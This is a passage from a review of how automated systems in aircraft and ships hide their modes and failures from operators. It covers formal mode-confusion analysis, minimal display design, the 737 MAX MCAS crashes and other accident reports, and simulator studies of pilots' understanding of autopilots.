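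Turning the wheel a moment earlier would only have changed the rate of climb, but now it took the autopilot out of the levelling-off manoeuvre, and nothing was armed to start the manoeuvre again. As the aircraft passed through 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The manoeuvre had been armed, but the autopilot had since disarmed it. He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

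Unlike the display in the worked example, the MD-88's distinguished the two situations. When the autopilot began levelling off, one window on the mode display changed to show altitude capture, and the window that listed armed functions went blank. An operator who noticed every label could have predicted what the wheel would do, but the captain had a tenth of a second to read them. In *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, a short outline of the case, the pilot checks the mode display and then reaches for the wheel, and the mode changes during the reach.

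After he turned the wheel, the blank window remained as a clue for roughly 15 seconds, judging by the altitudes and climb rate, but he did not act on it. The display was therefore adequate in the formal sense, but the crew still missed their altitude. Simulator studies of trained crews give further evidence that pilots overlook displayed modes.

### Searching every state

Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, proposed modelling the software and then searching the model for features that lead people into mistakes. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, kept a list of about 15 such features, including the indirect mode change, which happens without an explicit command from the operator. Leveson and Palmer examined a model of the MD-88 autopilot by hand and found the automatic change that caused the trouble.

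Rushby (2002) automated the search in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*. He used a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach and reports any sequence of events that breaks a stated rule. Engineers already used such programs to find design errors in computer hardware and communication protocols.

Rushby's model of the autopilot needed just two variables, the current climb or hold mode and whether capture was armed. A third variable recorded whether the pilot thought a capture was in force. Six events could change these variables. The pilot could select either of two climb modes, select altitude hold or press the capture button, and the aircraft could get near the chosen altitude or arrive at it. The rule was that the pilot should think a capture is in force exactly when

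*capture is armed* or *the autopilot is in altitude capture mode*.

A model checker called Murphi found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz computer. It was the sequence from the simulator, in which the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects a climb mode. Rushby applied the repair that Leveson and Palmer had suggested, ran the search again, and found another problem. He checked each further repair the same way.

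| Version of the autopilot | Mismatch that the search found |
|---|---|
| original | selecting a climb mode during levelling-off cancels the capture, but the pilot thinks it is still in force |
| capture stays armed until the aircraft arrives | selecting altitude hold cancels the capture, but the pilot thinks it is still in force |
| altitude hold only suspends the capture | pressing the capture button during levelling-off appears to cancel the capture, but the aircraft levels off anyway |
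| the capture button does nothing during levelling-off | none, in any of the 7 reachable states |

The first result is weak evidence for the method because Rushby already knew about the fault. The second is stronger evidence because that problem was also present in the specification that Leveson and Palmer had checked by hand. They had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals, and the second result also shows that fixing one surprise can easily create another.

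The clean result in the last row depends on the assumption that the pilot never presses the capture button during levelling-off. Rushby's model does not allow that press, so it leaves out a pilot who presses the button and thinks the capture is cancelled. Such a pilot would be in an augmenting state. To avoid that state, the pilot has to know when the button does nothing.

Rushby next gave the pilot an unreliable memory by adding an event that could reverse the pilot's belief at any time. This produced numerous mismatches. He then added a light that was on exactly when capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. The pilot could still be wrong between actions, but always correctly predicted what an action would do. In this model, a single light makes up for an unreliable memory, provided the pilot looks at it every time and nothing changes between the look and the action.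 On the MD-88, the mode changed between the two.

Rushby presented this as a demonstration and wrote that he had "no idea" whether his model matched the real autopilot. He argued that a rough model is still useful for finding faults. His model allowed some physically impossible sequences, such as arriving at an altitude before getting near it. If this looser model contains no mismatch, a stricter version will not contain one either. The looser model occasionally produces false alarms, which the analyst can remove by adding detail.

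The choice of mental model matters more. No one can read a pilot's mental model directly, so Rushby used what a pilot might reasonably expect and suggested taking such expectations from training materials. A test pilot in a simulator represents real pilots far better than this assumed model does, but can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences, so each approach can catch faults that the other misses.

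Rushby's examples had between 7 and 14 states, but model checkers at the time routinely handled tens of millions. *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, by Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, reports applying a related method to a realistic autopilot model. Model size is probably a smaller obstacle than deciding what the pilot expects.

### The smallest adequate display

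Degani and Heymann acknowledge that a designer could pass their test by showing the operator everything, but point out that the resulting displays and manuals would be unmanageable. They therefore look for the smallest display and user model that still let the operator do the task correctly. They find these by merging states whose differences do not matter to the operator.

Their main example is a vehicle transmission with eight internal states: three in low gear (L1 to L3), two in medium (M1 and M2) and three in high (H1 to H3). The driver changes gear with a lever, and the transmission moves between the states within each gear automatically. The driver's task is to know which gear the vehicle is in and which gear the lever will select next.

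A display with only the labels LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH does not tell operators enough to predict what the machine will do. Pushing the lever up from L1 or L2 selects medium, but from L3, which is also labeled LOW, it skips to high. An analyst can find out which states can share a label by starting with the groups that the task requires, then splitting any group whose members respond differently to the same event.

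| Step | Groups of states |
|---|---|
| start with the three gears | L1 L2 L3 / M1 M2 / H1 H2 H3 |
| the lever selects medium from L1 and L2, but high from L3 | L1 L2 / L3 / M1 M2 / H1 H2 H3 |
| an automatic up-shift from L1 leads to L2, but one from L2 leads to L3 | L1 / L2 / L3 / M1 M2 / H1 H2 H3 |

The last split is necessary if the driver can hear the automatic shifts but not see which state the transmission is in. The driver then has to count shifts, and so must distinguish L1 from L2. Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues analysed this version in *Learning System Abstractions for Human Operators* (2011) and found the same five states. A better signal can reduce what the operator has to track. If the dashboard had a light that came on in L3, for example, the driver would not have to count, and four labels would be enough.

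Combéfis and colleagues put the requirement into a formula. After any sequence of events that the operator can see, let *s* be the state of the machine and *u* the state of the user model. The user model gives the operator full control if

*commands(s) = commands(u)* and *observations(s) ⊆ observations(u)*.

The first part means that the operator knows exactly which commands are available. The second means that the operator is prepared for anything the machine might report. The user model may include reports that never come, since being ready for them does no harm. Allowing extra reports also makes states easier to merge, so M1 and M2 can share a label even though the transmission can shift up only from M1 and down only from M2.

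Formally, a display is adequate if it gives the operator enough information to always tell apart any two states that call for different expectations. It is the smallest adequate display if merging any more states would make it inadequate. Some machines have no adequate user model, because the same visible history can leave them in states where different commands work. When this happens, the software that Combéfis and colleagues built reports an example so that the designer can add a signal or change the machine.

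This also refines the claim that more capable automation needs more feedback. The size of the display depends on how much the added capability alters the results of the operator's actions, not on how complicated the machine is inside. Engineers could add hundreds of internal states to the transmission without adding a label, as long as the lever still behaved the same way. But when a machine can change by itself what the operator's next action will do, the display has to show the change.

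Changing the machine can also reduce what the display must show. In the original MD-88 logic, the armed and levelling-off states need separate labels because turning the wheel keeps the capture in the first state but cancels it in the second. Under Leveson and Palmer's repair, the wheel has the same effect in both states, so a pilot who only wants to change the climb no longer has to tell them apart. The benefit of Woods and Sarter's advice to simplify the rules for mode changes can therefore be measured by the number of labels it makes unnecessary.

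### What the method takes for granted

"Smallest" means smallest for a particular task, which somebody has to define correctly. The two climb modes can share a label if the pilot only needs to know whether the aircraft will level off, but they need separate labels if the pilot also has to manage airspeed.

A task written for normal flight may leave out what the operator needs when something fails. In the China Airlines case, if the task is to know whether the wings are level, an autopilot holding the wheel 7° to the left is equivalent to one holding it at its limit. The smallest display that passes the test would show the two as the same, hiding the autopilot's silent compensation. Adding "know whether the autopilot is near its limit" to the task would expose the problem, but the analyst would have to think of adding it. The analyst would also have to choose a wheel angle that counts as near,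 which raises the same difficulty with fixed thresholds as before.

Rushby says that his approach does not address operators who have trouble recalling the right mental model or who face excessive demands on their attention. A model checker treats five labels the same way whether the operator is in a quiet car or a busy cockpit. A display must pass the test to be observable, but only experiments can determine how much information people can use.

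The method also requires a complete list of the machine's states, which a system that has learned its behaviour from data does not come with. One approach is to learn a state machine from the system's behaviour, as Combéfis and colleagues did when they built user models with a standard algorithm called L\*. The algorithm needs to be told whether particular sequences of events are acceptable and whether the whole state machine it has built so far is correct. They could check the state machine because they already had a model of the system. For a neural network without such a model, a tester could try many sequences, but a rare mode might appear in none of them.

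*Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) belongs to this line of work and concerns cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. An analyst could use a learned model of this kind in Degani and Heymann's test, but the result would apply to the real system only as far as the model was accurate.

In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) learn a model of the person from a cognitive architecture, which is a computer simulation of how a person perceives and decides. The learned model is a small state machine, which they use to work out a safe way for the person and the automation to share control. They test the result against the full simulation and use any failures in the next round of learning. The analyst no longer has to guess a plausible mental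 model, but has to trust that the simulation represents a person accurately.

*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes an interface that shows the pilot which sensor is in use and which one the system recommends for the next step. The model includes a fault in which the pilot does not respond to an alert that the active sensor is unreliable, so the analysis covers an inattentive operator as well as an ideal one. To keep the analysis manageable, the model uses formal contracts that state how each component must behave, instead of modeling the components' inner workings. Any guarantee for the whole system therefore holds only while the learned components meet their contracts.

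## Accident and incident reports

Accident investigators reconstruct what a machine did and what its crew could see at the time, often second by second. Their reports give the most detailed evidence of how missing feedback contributes to disasters.

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing 157. The majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, blamed the 346 deaths on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and poor oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

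### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and they changed how it handled at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX handle like the NG, so that pilots could switch aircraft without simulator training. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, explains how MCAS worked.

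MCAS operated only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. When the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, it moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On Lion Air 610 it used the left sensor, which an engineer had fitted the day before and which read about 21° higher than the right.

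Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5°, which took about nine seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. But using the switches also reset MCAS, and if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS started again. Boeing assumed that pilots would undo each movement completely. If they undid only part of it, the remainder accumulated. Suppose each activation moves the stabiliser by *m* degrees and the pilot takes back *t* degrees. After *n* activations, the stabiliser is out of position by

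*n* × (*m* − *t*) degrees.

If each MCAS activation moved the stabiliser 2.5° nose-down and the pilots trimmed back 1.5° after each one, the net movement after four activations would be 4° nose-down. The stabiliser could move only 4.2° in that direction. A series of short corrections could therefore be worse than none, because MCAS would not have reset if the pilots had left the trim switches alone. The 2.5° limit applied to each activation and not to the total, so it protected the aircraft much less than it seemed to.

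Pilots had no way of knowing this, because neither their manuals nor their training covered MCAS. In March 2016, Boeing proposed removing it from the crew manual and from the list of differences between the two models, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background without crew input, that crews would not expect to encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures covered any malfunction.

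### What the Lion Air crew could see

The crew had plenty of signs that something was wrong, but none that identified the cause.

| What was happening | What the crew could see, hear or feel |
|---|---|
| the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by about 21° | nothing |
| the left sensor falsely indicated an approaching stall | the control columns shook from just after lift-off |
| the false reading distorted the captain's airspeed and altitude | messages that the two pilots' airspeeds and altitudes disagreed |
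| MCAS was moving the stabiliser | a heavier control column and a turning trim wheel |
| MCAS would start again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming | nothing |

The trim wheel beside the pilots turned whenever the stabiliser moved, so data about MCAS's actions were available but not very observable. An older system also turned the wheel automatically in normal flight, and KNKT thought the noise of the shaking columns might have drowned out the sound of the wheel. The first officer asked the air traffic controller for the aircraft's altitude and speed, but the altitude on the controller's radar came from the aircraft itself, so it could not show which instrument was right.

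The crew also had a checklist for unreliable airspeed, but it required a stable aircraft, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down. They never finished the checklist. Meanwhile, the controller gave them eight heading changes.

Until near the end of the flight, the captain kept control by trimming against each MCAS activation. He did not tell the first officer, who was busy with the checklist, how often he was doing this. After the first officer took over, MCAS moved the trim from 5.4 to 3.4 units, where a lower number means more nose-down, and the first officer corrected it only to 3.6. After further activations, the pull needed on the column reached 103 pounds, above the 75-pound limit in the regulations, and the aircraft kept descending. The captain had been compensating silently, much like the autopilot on the China Airlines flight in 1985. KNKT could not determine why he said nothing, but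 suggested that he might have been too busy or expected the first officer to notice.

Another crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. They switched off the trim motor after 12 activations in 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and flew on to Jakarta using the manual trim wheel. Before take-off they had talked with the engineer about the replacement of the sensor, which KNKT thought might have helped them. But the captain's report mentioned only the disagreements in airspeed and altitude. It left out the shaking columns and the switched-off motor, so the next crew did not learn the most useful part of what had happened.

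The crew of this earlier flight recovered without knowing about MCAS, but far more slowly than Boeing had assumed pilots would. Following FAA guidance, Boeing expected pilots to respond correctly within three seconds. The captain of the accident flight pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, but did not use the trim switches until MCAS's first activation had lasted ten seconds. When Boeing tested the failure in a simulator, it moved the stabiliser but did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause the movement, so its test pilots did not also have to cope with shaking columns and warning messages. In September 2019, the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations about such assumptions and how multiple alerts affect pilots.

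### The missing alert

Boeing had an alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors. The message AOA DISAGREE was supposed to appear when their readings differed by at least 10° for 10 seconds. It had been standard on new 737 NGs since 2006, and Boeing intended to keep it on the MAX. But the MAX's display software activated the message only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 20% of airlines had chosen the indicator, and Lion Air was not one of them.

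Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, concluded that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020. It reviewed that decision after the Lion Air crash and reached the same conclusion. In a statement carried by ASDNews (2019), Boeing called the alert and the indicator supplemental information that pilots did not need to operate the aircraft safely.

This defence has some merit. The procedure for the alert warned pilots that their airspeed and altitude readings might be wrong, but gave them no action to take. It did not mention MCAS, so a pilot who saw the message would not have learned why the nose kept dropping. In the terms of the formal analysis, the alert would have added a label to the display, but the pilot's model would still not have included MCAS pushing the nose down.

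KNKT nevertheless concluded that the missing alert made the fault harder for both pilots and maintenance staff to diagnose. The point about maintenance is probably stronger, because a message on the previous day's flight would have pointed directly to the sensor that the engineer had just replaced. Pilots trained on the NG knew about the message but not that their new aircraft could not display it, so they could easily have taken its absence to mean that the sensors agreed.

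The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had considered and rejected a light that would come on when MCAS was active. The light would have given the crew more information, but the manual would have needed an entry to explain it.

### The second crash

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told pilots to treat this kind of malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, which meant switching off the trim motor and turning the trim wheel by hand. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

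Better feedback might have led the pilots to act earlier, while they could still turn the trim wheel. By the time they did act, their main problem was directability, because they had no effective way to stop MCAS and still move the stabiliser.

Official investigators agree about the mechanism but not about how much the crews contributed. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports that the Ethiopian investigators gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS, and that the NTSB contested their report within days of its release. The summary from the French investigation bureau (BEA), *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, lists inappropriate crew actions alongside the damaged sensor and MCAS. Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that KNKT named nine contributing factors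 in the Lion Air crash. The ninth, which the Aviation Safety Network reproduces, cites weaknesses in the crew's flying, use of checklists and communication that had also appeared in their training.

### A lost signal and a false one

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. The NTSB found that about 52 minutes later, the cable to the ship's satellite navigation antenna had come loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading, without accounting for wind or current. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to detect the switch, so it steered by the estimates as if they were satellite positions.

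The *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, about 34 hours after leaving port according to RVS (2003), a research group at Bielefeld University. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, an error that had grown by an average of only half a mile an hour. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* puts the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

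The receiver signalled the problem, but no one noticed. BoatTest's *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty* describes a brief alarm on the bridge while the crew was busy leaving harbour, followed by a small "DR" on the receiver's display, where the officers could have read it at any time during the voyage.

Two other safeguards failed. The NTSB found that the autopilot's position-comparison alarm was set to go off at a difference of 200 metres. But the alarm compared the receiver's estimate with the autopilot's own, and both now came from the same speed and heading instruments, so the two estimates agreed closely even though both were wrong. RVS adds that someone had left the depth alarm at 0 metres instead of the usual 3, which made it useless. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, but it also criticised "error-inducing deficiencies" in the bridge's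 design.

The Dutch Safety Board investigated the accident involving Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 whose automation acted on a false height reading as it approached Amsterdam on 25 February 2009. At about 2,000 feet, the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, began to show −8 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used that altimeter, so it changed to the mode for the last moments of a landing and reduced the engines to idle.

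The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was working. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the descent path. One automated system was flying the approach while another was landing the aircraft, and the autopilot's corrections hid the loss of power for a while. The mode display changed to RETARD, the label for idle thrust. But the crew was joining the descent path from above, when pilots expect low power, so the label and the quiet engines fitted what they thought was happening. They did not recognise the falling speed until the control column shook to warn of a stall. They failed to recover the aircraft, and nine of the 135 people on board died.

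The crew of the *Royal Majesty* would have benefited most from a persistent, obvious warning that satellite positioning had stopped. A more prominent RETARD label might not have been enough for the Turkish crew, because the label had an innocent explanation. They needed to know why the mode had changed, because the reason would have led them to the altimeter.

### Better sensors or better feedback

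One could object that the 737 MAX crashes were a straightforward engineering failure and had little to do with feedback, because Boeing should not have let a single sensor control such a powerful system.

KNKT's figures support the objection. Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which allows up to one failure per 100,000 flight hours. KNKT thought it should have been "hazardous", which allows less than one per 10 million and generally requires two sensors. Over the previous 17 years, Boeing had recorded 25 stall warnings on 737s during or shortly after take-off, mostly from faulty angle-of-attack readings, in more than 240 million flight hours. That is roughly one per 10 million hours, so a single sensor would have been borderline at best under the stricter category.

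According to Boeing's *737 MAX software updates*, MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they differ by 5.5° or more with the flaps retracted. It also makes only one input each time the angle of attack rises too high, and an indicator shows the pilots when the sensors disagree. The sensors on Lion Air 610 differed by 21°, so the new comparison would have kept MCAS from activating whether or not the pilots had noticed a problem. This comparison is clearly a better way to prevent these two crashes than an alert that a busy crew would have had to notice and interpret.

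Dekker and Woods use the crashes as their main example of "wrong, strong and silent" automation. They reply that such fixes deal with one system at a time, and they expect the next mismatch between a machine's model and the world to arise elsewhere. The two other accidents partly support this, because both vehicles had redundant equipment. The ship's alarm compared two positions that depended on the same instruments, and the airliner had a working altimeter that its autothrottle did not use.

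Redundancy also creates a new need for feedback. When the MAX's sensors disagree, MCAS is unavailable, and the crew needs to know that the aircraft may handle differently. But the crew needs much less feedback for this than to diagnose MCAS during a dive.

### Eighteen cases re-analysed

A larger set of cases can show whether the same problems recur. Rayo and colleagues re-analysed 18 aviation incidents and accidents, in work that Woods summarises. They used process tracing, which follows an event step by step to see how it developed. They centred it on the automation, whereas investigators often centre it on the crew's decisions. They examined how mismatches arose between what people were doing, what the machines were doing and the actual situation, and how these mismatches were resolved or made worse.

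Besides automated systems that hid one another's faults, they found several other problems with observability:

- Changes in how the automation is configured can be hidden or poorly communicated, and crews can be unsure which system, or which person, has authority over a function.
- The available cues can be too ambiguous or unreliable for a crew to work out what is wrong.
- Too many alerts can obscure the ones that matter.

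Systems that catch failures can fail too. If they miss a fault, the crew may diagnose it late, and if they raise a false alarm, the crew may respond inappropriately. Rayo and colleagues also found that connections between systems can make supposedly independent backups fail together, as happened with the *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm. Misbehaving automation can also speed events up, leaving the crew less time to understand it.

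They also found that crews play a central part in resolving these problems, usually by changing which automated systems are active. People who read only about flights that crashed can easily forget this.

Almost all the findings describe what automation *can* do. Eighteen cases are enough to establish that, but not to show how common or dangerous each problem is. That would also require knowing how often the problem occurs on ordinary flights, which accident reports rarely include. Suppose 12 of the 18 flights had included a hidden change of configuration. This would be strong evidence that such changes are dangerous if they occurred on 1% of ordinary flights, but no evidence if they occurred on two-thirds of them.

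Hindsight is another difficulty. KNKT lists three ways the Lion Air crew could have recovered: leave the trim switches alone, trim fully after each MCAS activation, or switch off the trim motor. The first was almost impossible to think of without knowing how MCAS reset. Hindsight can also make a display look worse than it was, because the reader knows which signal mattered, while the designer had to choose which of hundreds to make prominent without knowing which one a future crew would need.

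### What incident databases add

Incident databases include many flights that ended safely. *Aircraft automation and human performance* (Hörhager, 2025) examined 496 first-hand pilot reports from 2017 to 2024 in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The problems included departures from assigned altitudes, unstable approaches, terrain warnings and errors in programming the flight computer. A second person also classified reports, and Hörhager measured how well the two agreed using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

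The 496 reports confirm that pilots still have trouble with automation on current aircraft. They don't show how often this happens, because pilots choose what to report and Hörhager selected reports about automation. Mode changes that pilots never noticed would also be missing.

In a survey of 145 airline pilots by Joris Field, pilots reported an average of two episodes of mode confusion a year, according to Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*. For a pilot who makes 300 flights a year, that would be one episode every 150 flights. This estimate depends on pilots' memories, but if it is even roughly right, the vast majority of these episodes end harmlessly.

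In a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Perez Gago (2025) examined whether telling pilots about a failure helps them respond to it. Perez Gago collected investigation reports from around the world from 2000 to 2024 and judged whether pilots had responded appropriately to each system failure. Pilots responded appropriately more often on newer generations of aircraft. They did worst with failures of instruments and navigation, followed by fuel systems and then automatic flight systems.

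Pilots were more likely to respond appropriately when an alert message was the first sign of an electrical or hydraulic failure, but messages made no substantial difference for instruments and navigation, fuel or automatic flight. Perez Gago attributes the difficulty with instruments and automatic flight to their complexity. A pilot who sees a message about low hydraulic pressure knows most of what there is to know, but one who sees a message about a faulty sensor still has to work out which other systems use it and what they will do next.

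This comparison is some of the best evidence from real flights that observability matters more than data availability, but it is only a correlation. Newer aircraft differ from older ones in many ways besides their alerts, and investigators are more likely to write a report when a failure leads to serious trouble. If they investigate well-handled hydraulic failures more often than well-handled autopilot failures, the comparison would make pilots look worse with autopilots than they are.

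### What counts as an automation failure

Counting failures requires a definition of failure, and the 737 MAX is a hard case. MCAS's software did what Boeing had designed it to do with the reading it received, so some people argued that the automation had not failed at all. Skraaning and Jamieson, whose own research concerns nuclear power plants, began a wider debate on the subject in 2024. They complained that experiments mostly relied on one kind of failure, in which the automation suddenly stops working for no apparent reason, and proposed a broader classification:

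- In an *elementary failure*, the automation loses a function, for instance because an instrument breaks.
- In a *systemic failure*, automation behaves badly because of how its parts and surroundings interact. It may act on a misconfigured sensor, operate outside the conditions it was designed for, or hide a failed component by compensating for it.
- In an *interaction breakdown*, the design stops people and automation from working together properly, for instance through hidden modes or a poor division of authority.

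They put the mistakes and misconceptions of people and organisations in a separate group. A single accident can belong in more than one category. The MCAS crashes fit the description of a systemic failure, but the crews' inability to see or override MCAS was also an interaction breakdown.

The proposal drew fifteen commentaries. Dekker and Woods argued that "the automation" should include the sensors, alerts and controls as well as the software, because a narrower definition makes it look more reliable than it is. Skraaning and Jamieson agreed, but objected that the "wrong, strong and silent" account makes for good stories but contains no ideas that experimenters can test. That is a fair criticism of an argument based on accidents, although the account does suggest which variables an experiment should change.

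Mumaw, who works on aviation, thought that human factors specialists should specify how an interface conveys what the automation is doing, whether or not it is working, rather than spend their time defining failures. This view has practical appeal, because the Lion Air crew needed to know that something was repeatedly moving the stabiliser, however the failure was classified. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that researchers should first understand which failures recur, so that they can prevent problems instead of correcting interfaces after each accident. Endsley pointed out that Skraaning and Jamieson had no evidence that their categories affect operators differently, and the two have since been running nuclear control room simulations to find out.

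The definition also affects which experiments researchers run. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of road vehicle automation and used the classification to sort the failures in them. Most of the failures they classified involved unexpected or hidden modes, and many studies used similar scenarios in which the driver had to take over. Only two studies used a systemic failure, the category that includes automation acting on a bad sensor reading.

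## Simulator studies with trained crews

In a simulator, researchers can give many crews the same problem and count how many notice it. They cannot get this count from accident reports. Simulator studies also use trained people doing realistic work, so their results are more likely to apply to real cockpits and control rooms than results from studies of students.

### What pilots knew about their autopilots

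Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, examined how well airline pilots understood the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, which can fly the aircraft in many modes. To make a quick change, pilots dial a target, such as an altitude, into a panel and select a mode that will reach it. For a longer plan, they type a route into a computer and select modes that follow it. The vertical navigation mode, for instance, calculates a descent path and when to start down. The system can also change modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude or its speed leaves a safe range.

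Sarter and Woods first sent questionnaires about problems to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. As with the incident databases, the replies show what kinds of trouble occur but not how often. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. In another 38, pilots had trouble with the logic of the vertical navigation mode, mostly because they could not picture the path it had calculated.

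One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did not update the cruising altitude in the computer. When the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and its airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots. Once the crew understood why and started down, the computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path. The outdated altitude was available in the computer, but the crew had to work out for themselves that it was the cause.

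Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The crews soon mastered the standard procedures, but many still had trouble with unusual situations in the last sessions. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle does during a normal takeoff but be unable to apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

They then built these problems into a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty pilots flew it individually, with an instructor acting as both the other pilot and the air traffic controller. Fourteen were experienced on the 737-300, and six were about to finish their training for it. Some tests were events during the flight, and others were questions, which the pilots mostly answered during quiet periods.

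Most pilots handled routine tasks well, such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. They did much worse on less common situations.

| Task or question | Result |
|---|---|
| abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 of 20 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle |
| predict the autothrottle's mode labels during takeoff | 5 of 20 named both labels |
| say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 knew the altitude |
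| leave approach mode once it is guiding the aircraft down | 3 of 20 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |
| explain how the system controls speed on a calculated descent path | 9 of 20 knew |

The aborted takeoff is the most worrying of these. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the engines to takeoff power, so if a pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting it, the throttles will move forward again. When asked directly, three of the 16 pilots who had left out the disconnection realised their omission. One of the four who gave the right answer thought disconnecting was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

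However, these answers measure what pilots know, not how often they miss events. In a real aborted takeoff, the throttles would push against the pilot's hand, which is much stronger feedback than a label, so many pilots might recover, although they could lose seconds and runway.

The survey included a case similar to the approach mode question. Air traffic control had told a crew on final descent to hold their altitude and turn left. The crew tried two other modes, but neither engaged, and they finally switched off all the automation. They knew what the aircraft was doing and wanted it to stop, so their problem was directability.

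One planted event tested whether pilots would notice a failure. At about 3,000 feet, the simulator cut off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and the beam's indications disappeared from the display the pilots were looking at. Sarter and Woods did not time the responses, but they observed that some pilots took several minutes to realise what had happened. At a typical descent rate of 750 feet a minute, an aircraft at 3,000 feet reaches the ground in four minutes.

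The only sign on the main display was that something had disappeared. The MD-88 crew in the "kill the capture" case had a similar problem when the window listing armed functions went blank. A blank space may let a formal analysis distinguish two states, but it does little to attract attention.

The 14 experienced pilots averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, but they did much better than the six trainees on only three tasks. All six trainees failed to predict what the system would do if they asked for too steep a climb, but only five of the experienced pilots did. The limited benefit of experience is consistent with Norman's argument that a wrong mental model can last a long time if nothing contradicts it. Pilots can fly for years, for example, without needing to leave approach mode quickly.

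Experience taught pilots which mode suited which situation. For an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, 79% of the experienced pilots programmed the computer, because they felt they had time. Near the ground, most of them used the panel, which let them keep looking up. They were also far less likely than the trainees to forget to engage a mode after entering a target. Pilots evidently learned from situations they met often, so the remaining gaps in their knowledge were mostly in what they rarely used.

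### More independent automation

The Airbus A320's automation had more autonomy and authority than that of earlier airliners. Sarter and Woods surveyed A320 pilots in 1997 to collect examples of automation surprises and to learn how the pilots monitored the aircraft. They then ran a simulation of a complete flight.

Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, found that mode errors and automation surprises still occurred on the A320. There also seemed to be more situations in which pilots could respond too late, or not at all, to undesirable system behavior. They suggested that the system's greater autonomy and the closer connections between its parts might be responsible.

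If they are right, greater autonomy changes the kind of error that matters most. The main danger with a machine that waits for commands is giving the wrong one, but when a machine acts by itself, pilots can also fail by doing nothing, and they need to notice a problem before they can intervene. This supports the claim that more autonomous machines need more feedback, but the A320 differed from earlier aircraft in many ways besides its autonomy, so the comparison is only suggestive.

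### Where pilots look

Pilots can miss a mode change because they do not look at the label or do not understand it. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) separated these possibilities by tracking the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots. The pilots flew a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with several events designed to test their monitoring, and then took a test of their mental models.

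Pilots looked at basic instruments, such as airspeed and altitude, much more than at the mode labels. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes the system made by itself. In other cases, they looked at a label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

A more noticeable label could help a pilot who has not looked at it, but not one who has read it and drawn the wrong conclusion, as may have happened with the RETARD label on the Turkish Airlines flight. A display that shows where the aircraft will go could help both pilots, because they would not have to work that out from a label.

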